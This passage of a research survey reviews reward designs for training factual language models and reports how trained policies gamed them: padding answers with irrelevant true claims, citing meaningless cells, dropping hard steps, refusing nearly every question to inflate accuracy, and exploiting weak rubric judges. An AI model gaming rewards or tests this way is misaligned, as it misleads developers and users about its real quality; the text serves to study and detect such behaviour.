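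The policy's reward was a weighted sum of all the scores with a KL penalty, and each score was added at the end of the segment it rated. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sentence "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The next sentence, which correctly explains that the boiling point is lower there, gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality. The whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness.

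Adding up sentence scores tends to encourage long answers, while averaging them tends to encourage short ones, even with the same checker. With the values in this example, a relevant sentence has a positive expected score if its chance $p$ of counting as factual is above 20%, since $0.3 + 0.5(2p-1) > 0$ when $p > 0.2$. Under the averaged reward, the same sentence helps only if its chance of support is higher than the answer's current average.

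Wu and colleagues report fewer errors of all three kinds than with ordinary preference-based training, in both human and automatic evaluation. They also found that the three reward models compete during training, and that changing their weights produced policies with distinctly different behaviour. Competition is plausible because adding text is the simplest way to make an answer more complete, while removing text is the simplest way to avoid irrelevant and false statements. This competition may be useful, since an answer that exploits one term scores lower on another.

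None of the three terms concerns copying. Pham and colleagues used a baseline reward that, like Wu and colleagues' design, scores support sentence by sentence, and it increased copying in every setting. Assigning credit to the right sentence doesn't prevent copying if the reward favours copied text.

### Rewards for citations

Citations let a reader check an answer, but a reward for them needs protection against both missing and excessive ones. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used three terms:

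- Correctness gives +0.2 for each item on a list of key facts that the answer contains and −0.2 for each one it omits.
- Citation recall gives +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support and −0.2 for each other sentence.
- Citation precision gives +0.2 for each citation that helps support its sentence and −0.2 for each that doesn't.

A sentence that cites one supporting passage gets a reward of 0.4. If it cites all five available passages and only one helps, it gets 0.2 for recall, 0.2 for the useful citation and −0.8 for the other four. The total is −0.4, the same as for an unsupported sentence with one useless citation, so citing everything lowers the reward. The correctness term similarly discourages saying too little. If there are five key facts to cover, an answer with one safe, well-cited sentence that includes none of them gets 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6.

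The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had first learned to cite by imitating ChatGPT's answers. They used two methods, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In rejection sampling, the model generated several continuations at each sentence, kept the combinations with the highest reward and learned from the best result. Rejection sampling helped more than reinforcement learning, but using both in turn worked best and beat ChatGPT on average on all three sets of questions.

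Citation quality improved across the trained models, while correctness held steady or rose. However, reinforcement learning alone did not improve citation recall on one set of questions or coverage of key facts on another. Huang and colleagues also tried giving the model the same total reward as a single score at the end of the answer, which worked less well on nearly every measure. As with ASC, training seems to work better when each reward is tied to the sentence that earned it.

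These results are good evidence that citation terms don't have to reduce correctness when the developer has a list of the facts an answer should contain. They are weaker evidence of better grounding, because the main evaluation used the same automatic measures as the reward. Those measures also don't detect copying, so a copied sentence that cites the passage it came from would earn the full 0.4.

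### Citing cells in a table

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, applied a similar reward to questions about tables. The model writes its answer as a series of steps and lists the cells that support each one. What the reward measures is source faithfulness, even though it applies to reasoning steps, because a cell can support a step that had no influence on the answer. The reward is

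$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{pars}} + R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ measures word overlap with the correct answer. $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the share of cited cells that exist in the table, and $R_{\text{faith}}$ is the average probability, according to an entailment model, that the cited cells support each step. The parsimony term $R_{\text{pars}}$ discourages the model from citing every cell. A step scores 1 if it cites up to three cells and loses 0.2 for each additional cell, with a minimum of 0. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ subtracts 1 if a program can't read the output.

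Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy first trained the six models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate 1,000 example solutions. The models learned the format almost perfectly, but their average faithfulness score was only 0.224. GRPO with the combined reward raised it to 0.826. The researchers then retrained two of the models, leaving out one reward term each time.

| Model and reward | Answer overlap | Faithfulness | Parsimony |
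|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before GRPO | 0.576 | 0.234 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 7B, all terms | 0.619 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| Qwen 7B, no faithfulness term | 0.635 | 0.117 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B, no parsimony term | 0.612 | 0.952 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B, no citation term | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.993 |
| Llama 8B, before GRPO | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.830 |
| Llama 8B, all terms | 0.647 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, no faithfulness term | 0.638 | 0.031 | 0.996 |
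| Llama 8B, no parsimony term | 0.626 | 0.899 | 0.575 |
| Llama 8B, no citation term | 0.617 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

Without the faithfulness term, the faithfulness score fell well below its level before GRPO, so the other terms evidently pushed it down. A step that cited any single cell got full marks for valid citation and for parsimony, so choosing the right cell earned nothing extra. Answers were as good as with the full reward, and someone who checked only for correct answers, valid citations and tidy formatting would have seen no sign that the citations had become meaningless.

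Without the auxiliary parsimony term, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. They had cited fewer before GRPO, so training on the remaining terms encouraged longer lists, presumably because a longer list is more likely to include the right cell. Yet the main measure, the faithfulness score, was slightly lower than with the parsimony term, because irrelevant cells made it harder for the entailment model to detect support.

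The figure of 0.826 needs more caution, because the same entailment model supplied the reward and the evaluation, and no human checked the citations. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this problem but offer two reassurances. They argue that a model merely gaming the score wouldn't collapse without the faithfulness term, but a policy that had learned to exploit the entailment model would also lose its high score once training stopped rewarding it. They also point to better answers after GRPO, but in the ablation Qwen's answers improved even more without the faithfulness term.

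Another reason for doubt is that the responses became shorter. Their average length fell from about 250 tokens to between 71 and 211, and some models ended up writing a single step, although the examples they had imitated contained three or four. Since $R_{\text{faith}}$ is an average over steps, a policy can raise it by omitting the steps that are hard to support, just as the policies trained on sentence-level support omitted difficult sentences. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy leave open whether the shorter responses are usefully concise or too compressed.

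## Training runs on answers from memory

A policy that answers without documents has nothing to copy, but it can still raise a factuality score without making its answers more useful. It can pad an answer with true but off-topic statements, stop after one safe fact, or decline to answer. Chen and colleagues designed a reward to block the first two exploits, and Amatya and colleagues later tried to reproduce the results of that method and four others.

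### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Training a model to reason about math and code doesn't seem to make it more factual. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, Chen and colleagues found support for 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions, with the reward

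$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}].$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answer and $F$ is the number it finds supported. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the answer $y$ to a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ from the untrained model. A response that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets −1.

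The first term rewards precision. A policy can reach perfect precision with a single safe fact, so the second term rewards detail. The second term is logarithmic, so each further claim adds less reward than the one before. Neither term depends on whether the facts answer the question. A policy that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every prompt would score well on both, so the reward includes a third term to prevent this.

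The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. One true claim scores 0.5, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so this term already discourages one-sentence answers.

The term also rewards padding. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 earns 15/21, or 0.71. Adding ten true claims about something else raises this to 25/31, or 0.81. That gain of 0.09 is almost as large as the 0.1 that Chen and colleagues gave for winning the judge's comparison. An extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is above the term's current value, which is nearly always the case for general facts about a profession or a country.

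### What each term did

Chen and colleagues first had the model imitate its own most precise answers and then trained it with Dr.GRPO. The table gives averages over the six question sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
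| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The detail term was meant to prevent terse answers, but training on precision alone did not produce them. The policy gave more supported claims than before, but GPT-4o chose its answers less often, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Of the five trained models, the one with the detail term added had the highest precision but the lowest preference rate, so a developer who monitored only precision and detail would have chosen it.

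The size of that effect is a little puzzling. The policy wrote eight more supported claims per answer, even though at λ = 0.01, going from 15 to 25 supported claims adds only 0.005 to the detail term. Part of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The relevance term restored the preference rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The main published model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to zero, so its gains of 23.1 points in precision and 23% in supported claims came without any explicit reward for detail.

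To guard against overfitting to one checker, Chen and colleagues evaluated the models with the original VeriScore, which runs on different language models from the fast version they used in training. But both versions give credit for irrelevant facts, so the evidence on relevance comes only from GPT-4o. The average of 54.4% covers results ranging from 65.2% on LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects and concepts, to 47.1% on Factory, the set on which the untrained model was least precise. No human checked the answers, because of the cost.

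The same loss of quality appeared without GRPO. A model trained with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

### Reproducing five methods

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method's published experiment, using the original code, data and trained models where available. They could not fully reproduce any of the five experiments.

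In a replication, FLAME, which applies DPO to answers ranked by precision, beat standard DPO on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6. Its claim to preserve helpfulness did not replicate: its win rate was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. FactAlign labels individual answers and sentences as good or bad. Its released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model, but a retrained version scored 2.6 points lower. The retraining left out a set of general-purpose data, and FactAlign's original experiments also showed a small loss without it.

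Chen and colleagues' method raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of everyday requests for information. The published gains were 21.2 and 19.5 points. The number of supported claims fell instead of rising.

Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models with the same questions, checker and judge. The table shows some of the results. Relevant precision counts a claim only if it is supported and a language model rates it as relevant to the prompt.

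| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Relevant precision | TruthfulQA accuracy | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% | 3.2% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% | 3.2% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% | 3.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% | 5.2% |
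| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% | 4.9% |

Only two long-answer results were significantly better than the untrained model's. FAITH had higher relevant precision on biographies, but its answers there averaged less than one claim each. Chen and colleagues' method raised F1@K by 0.017 when only relevant claims were counted, but this gain was no longer significant when the budget $K$ increased from 20 claims to 23.

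### How much of this was reward hacking

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favoured format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance, and that the models exploited this. Their claim about the rewards has good support. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model trained by Chen and colleagues' method replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. It gave 0.67 to an answer about the singer Kiri Te Kanawa when the question was about Rangi Te Kanawa.

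Those examples came from the first run, which left out the relevance term. A second run included it, but the judge preferred the trained model's answer only about a third of the time, so the term added about 0.03 to a mean reward of roughly 0.3. The two runs scored within two points of each other on long answers.

It is less clear whether training taught the model to pad its answers. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of this method's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The highest was about 46%. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4.1 points for the trained model and 6.8 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the trained model lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. Padding was already common before training, and the reward did not remove it.

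FAITH's one-word answers came from its supervised stage, not its reward. In that stage, the model imitated short reference answers from quiz-style datasets, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The average was still 3 after reinforcement learning. FAITH's reward model accepts any answer that appears inside the reference answer, so it did little to encourage longer ones.

Most of the large loss on TruthfulQA under Chen and colleagues' method also came before reinforcement learning. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 23.1%. Across all the methods, the final training stage changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer scores by less than three points, so the models can't have learned to exploit the reward much during that stage.

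The study was also small. It used one model with 8 billion parameters and trained it once with each method, updating only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaving the original weights fixed. Chen and colleagues' method ran for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and Amatya and colleagues predicted before testing that the gain would be far smaller than the published one. The null result is good evidence that these methods don't deliver reliable gains on a small training budget, but it leaves largely open what Chen and colleagues' reward does in a full-length run.

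### Checking the measurements

The differences between methods were so small that the choice of measurement could easily change how they ranked. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, only two fifths of the previously supported claims still passed, and Chen and colleagues' method went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

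The treatment of answers without claims mattered even more for FAITH, whose precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1% when they counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out. Changing the judge model affected the main conclusions less, since the two large losses on TruthfulQA remained under a second judge.

The human audit that found VeriScore rejecting too many true claims also found that its relevance filter removed too many relevant ones. The two annotators worked independently, without seeing the automatic labels, and both decided that 24 of the 300 claims weren't claims at all. Where they agreed on relevance, the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The true amount of padding is therefore probably smaller than the figures above.

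### Deciding in advance which facts count

Padding would earn much less reward if answers were checked against a list of the facts they should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built such lists from the model's own knowledge. They sampled eight answers to each question from the untrained model, extracted the claims, kept those that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant items.

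The reward has three main terms. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly. Checklist precision is the share of correct statements among those that match or contradict the checklist. Truthfulness is the average score that a small model, trained on verified claims, gives to all the claims in the answer. Minor terms cover general quality, length and format.

The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model as the weight moved from the checklist to truthfulness. Recall and precision are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

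| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred, LongFact | Preferred, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| Checklist terms only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness, equal weight | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the exploit that Chen and colleagues had expected but not found in their precision-only run. The policy became more precise by leaving things out, and the judge rated its answers very poorly. The formula may explain the difference, because a plain average gives one safe claim a score of 1, while $F/(T+1)$ gives it 0.5. Rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effect, leaving precision slightly below its starting level. The high preference rates deserve some caution because the opponent was a model with no instruction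 training and only ten examples to follow.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a reward term that simply counts claims. On a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a FActScore reward alone led to a preference rate of 29.6% on LongFact. Adding the count raised it to 70.3%. In Chen and colleagues' runs, a detail term had lowered the preference rate. These results may be compatible, because the FActScore reward had reduced recall on LongWiki and so left the policy with missing facts to restore, whereas Chen and colleagues' policy was already writing more supported claims than before training and had to search more widely for extra ones.

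The checklist gives no credit for facts that none of the eight samples contained. An answer can still raise its average truthfulness by adding safe, irrelevant claims, although these don't increase the recall term.

### Why correctness rewards teach guessing

Short questions offer fewer opportunities for padding, but the reward must still assign some value to "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns $r_c$, a wrong one $r_w$ and an abstention $r_a$. A policy with probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

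$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

If the reward depends only on correctness, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a reward with one that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the second reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above one half.

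GRPO applies the threshold to each question separately. In a group with three-valued rewards, an abstention gets a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Under the correctness reward, all rewards are equal in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, so the policy learns nothing from it. If the group also contains a right answer, GRPO discourages abstentions as much as errors.

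Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages for answers produced without retrieved documents.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 8B, correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 8B, three values | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
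| Qwen 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 7B, correctness only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 7B, three values | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The correctness reward raised both models' share of right answers by about 5 points, as intended. But it also raised their share of wrong answers by about 10 points, and the models almost stopped declining to answer. Someone who can't check the answers is probably worse off as a result.

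With the three-valued reward, the Llama model's right answers fell by only 1.1 points, while its wrong answers fell by 32.6. If it had declined more questions at random, its right answers would have dropped to about 19%, so it must have learned something about which questions it was likely to get wrong. The Qwen model was less selective and lost nearly a fifth of its right answers.

Changing the reward for abstention moves the policy along this trade-off. Wei and colleagues tried three values of this reward on the Llama model and supplied it with retrieved documents.

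| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend zero, which gives the best score when right answers count +1 and wrong ones −1. It scores best partly because the training reward and the evaluation use the same values. In medicine, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than an abstention, a developer might reasonably choose the last row.

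The model's tendency to decline questions barely carried over to math. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it declined only 2.7% of the problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A supervised method that taught the model to write "I don't know" for questions it had failed in 256 attempts made it decline 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

### When declining becomes the exploit

KnowRL gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining, with further terms for format and for facts in the reasoning. On the correctness term alone, answering earns a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. On hard questions, declining every time would be close to the best policy.

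Amatya and colleagues saw this in four of their KnowRL runs, where refusals reached 97% to 100% and the average response shrank from 344 tokens to 89. Each of these runs either skipped the initial supervised stage or used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times the rate in the paper. With the supervised stage and the lower rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%. The reward was the same, so its optimum doesn't determine what behavior a training run of limited length will reach.

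KnowRL's released model shows how such a policy can look like an improvement. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published gain. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, and its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Out of 500 questions, the number it answered correctly fell from 9 to 2.

Wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, so users may still be better off. But as with FLAME, the metric makes a more cautious model look more knowledgeable.

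FAITH aims to make the decision to answer or decline explicit. It estimates from repeated samples whether the model can answer a question correctly, writes the estimate into the prompt, and adjusts the reward to match. In the reproduction, the estimator marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown, but the model almost never declined to answer.

### All-or-nothing rewards

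A reward without partial credit removes the benefit of padding a response with true but irrelevant claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Padding therefore can't make up for an error or raise the reward of an error-free response above 1.

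This reward favours short answers instead. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with thirty claims passes 21% of the time. An answer of "I don't know" always passes. The verifier also checks only for contradictions, so the reward does not penalise an invented detail that none of the retrieved pages mentions.

Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to limit this. With a reward of 0 or 1, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ from the textbook formula is the same for every passing answer, so detailed answers that pass keep their frequency relative to short answers that pass. Short answers as a group still become more common, because more of them pass.

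False claims became much rarer after training, while the number of correct claims per answer stayed nearly the same. According to the paper's introduction, 76.2% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers were wrong before training. The all-or-nothing reward lowered this to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% when VeriScore's precision was the reward and 66.9% with DPO. The results section puts the starting rate at 61.9%, so the all-or-nothing reward's relative reduction, about 39%, is safer to quote than the levels. The evaluation required support for each claim, a stricter test than the training reward, so leniency about unverifiable details can't explain the gain.

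On short questions, where the prompt invited the model to admit uncertainty, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, averaged over PopQA (questions about entities of varying popularity) and GPQA (expert-level science questions). The abstract reports 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, which matches this average only if the figures are percentage points. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy stayed about the same, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

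The all-or-nothing reward also did less damage to other skills. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the score fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which makes large losses unlikely. Their VeriScore baseline also lacked the relevance term that Chen and colleagues had found necessary to protect answer quality. The comparison therefore shows that all-or-nothing scoring beats precision alone, but not whether it beats precision with a relevance term.

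### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

A long answer can contain some claims that the model is sure of and others that it should leave out. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model list its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, so that a program could drop the doubtful ones before the final answer. The obvious approach is to reward correctness and accurate confidence together. For claims with correctness $z_k$ (1 or 0) and stated confidence $p_k$, they tried

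$$r = \sum_k \big[z_k + 1 - (z_k - p_k)^2 - \epsilon\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed charge per claim that discourages padding. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right.

Once most claims are correct, the policy loses little reward by giving them all the same confidence. If 84% are right, a confidence of 0.9 on every claim earns only 0.14 less per claim than perfect foresight would. Liu and Wang add that GRPO compares whole responses containing different claims, so differences in correctness outweigh differences in confidence. Adding the confidence term also cancels much of the charge's protection against padding, because with $\epsilon = 0.6$, the value in their main experiments, a false claim marked with a confidence of 0 earns +0.4.

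Their alternative trains the two properties in separate stages. After a stage that enforces format and relevance, DPO trains confidence on pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidence scores. GRPO then rewards only correctness, and the update skips the words that express confidence. The table shows results on FactBench, a set of difficult prompts from real users. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one, so random scores would give 0.5.

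| Training after the first stage | Correct claims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.605 |
| Both properties in one reward (GRPO) | 83.9% | 0.620 |
| Confidence only (GRPO) | 78.5% | 0.602 |
| Confidence only (DPO) | 82.5% | 0.648 |
| Confidence (DPO), then correctness (GRPO) | 84.4% | 0.667 |

The combined reward hardly hurt correctness but barely improved confidence, so training again raised the property that was easier to raise. Separating the stages wasn't enough by itself, because GRPO didn't improve confidence even when that was all it optimized. Even at the best result, 0.667, confidence is still a fairly weak guide to which claims are false.

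Liu and Wang also report a 39.9% relative improvement over Chen and colleagues on biographies, from 47.1% to 65.9% of claims correct. They took the first figure from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method. Their model also lists its own claims, while VeriScore had to extract the claims from Chen and colleagues' answers. The papers' scores aren't on the same scale either. The same untrained Llama model scored 25.9% on biographies in Chen and colleagues' tests, 35.1% in Amatya and colleagues' and 45.7% in Liu and Wang's. That range of 19.8 percentage points is wider than the reported improvement of 18.8 points.

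## Training runs scored by rubrics and model judges

Checking claims one at a time can show whether a medical answer is accurate, but not whether it gives the advice the patient needs. For medical questions and others like them, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, and have a judge model decide which criteria an answer meets. The reward is then a sum of many small terms, some of them much easier to earn than others.

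### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric gives each item $k$ a weight $w_k$. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an answer shouldn't do. A language model often writes the rubric items. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model writes them from the question and a reference answer, and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

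Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and the rubric has five items.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 4 | yes | yes |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | yes | yes |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 2 | no | yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts | 1 | no | yes |
| Uses clear headings | 1 | no | yes |
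| Reward | | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Answer B also recommends aspirin to bring the fever down. Doctors advise against aspirin for young children because it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. No item covers this, so B gets full marks. If the rubric added an item for "no medically incorrect statements" with a weight of 1, B would still win, with a reward of 0.91 to A's 0.64. The new item would need a weight above 4, more than the one for urgent care, for A to win.

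Real rubrics have a similar imbalance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 items from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics. Items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

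The incentive to exploit a rubric reward is visible before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how a standard rubric reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it.

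### What a weak judge rewards

Rubric rewards can go wrong because the judge mis-scores answers or because the rubric omits criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used as rewards. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

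Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. When the researchers used the weak judge to train policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, the rate rose nearly as it had in the 7-billion-parameter run.

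These rates are not shares of all credited items. Part of the rise may also come from slower real progress, because the judge's random errors then make up a larger share of new credits. But the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off, which is better evidence of exploitation. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. So the policy improved a good deal before it began to exploit the judge, and it kept most of that improvement.

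HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by the end, while with the strong judge they reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by the kind of error the judge had made:

- In 36.0% of cases the item required several things and the answer had only some of them, such as two warning signs instead of three.
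- In 34.6% the judge inferred something the answer never stated. It might treat "keep an eye on her" as advice to see a doctor if the fever lasts.
- In 29.4% the judge accepted a related idea, or any mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, both subjects and all stages of training. Training seems to have produced more of the same errors and no new kinds. All three kinds reward text that comes close to an item without meeting it. (GPT-5.4, a panel member, wrote the descriptions behind this classification, so they aren't an independent account of what went wrong.)

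On roughly 3,200 graded items in each subject, the panel members' verdicts matched those of medical and science experts with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails) of 79 to 81. The strong training judge scored about 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. Training against the weak judge gave much worse results, even though it scored only about five points lower. The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, and a judge may well be less accurate on answers from a model trained to score well with a judge.

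### The self-internalization gap

Running three large judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. They compute it on 300 prompts:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token of each answer with the rubric in view, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
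3. They calculate it again for the same answer with only the question in view, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. The gap is the average of the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big].$$

If an answer's log-probability averages −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it.

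This works because the answers written with the rubric in view were good from the start. On medical questions in the weak-judge run, the panel scored them at 0.75 before training and up to 0.83 later, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. They were a stable target, so the gap measured progress toward it. With the weak judge, the gap narrowed for part of training and then levelled off or widened, whereas with the strong judge it kept narrowing to the last checkpoint. The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs.

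Developers can use the gap to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at all three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest gave up at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping at the highest training reward gave up between 0.45% and 1.81%. These losses are small, so the gap is probably most useful as a warning that further training is wasted or harmful.

The gap doesn't show which items the policy is exploiting. It also can't show a flaw in the rubric, because its target answers follow the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap didn't indicate a problem, although other judges rated the final answers worse than the untrained model's.

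### When the rubric is the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare that run's final answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers had become worse.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Before training | After training |
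|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

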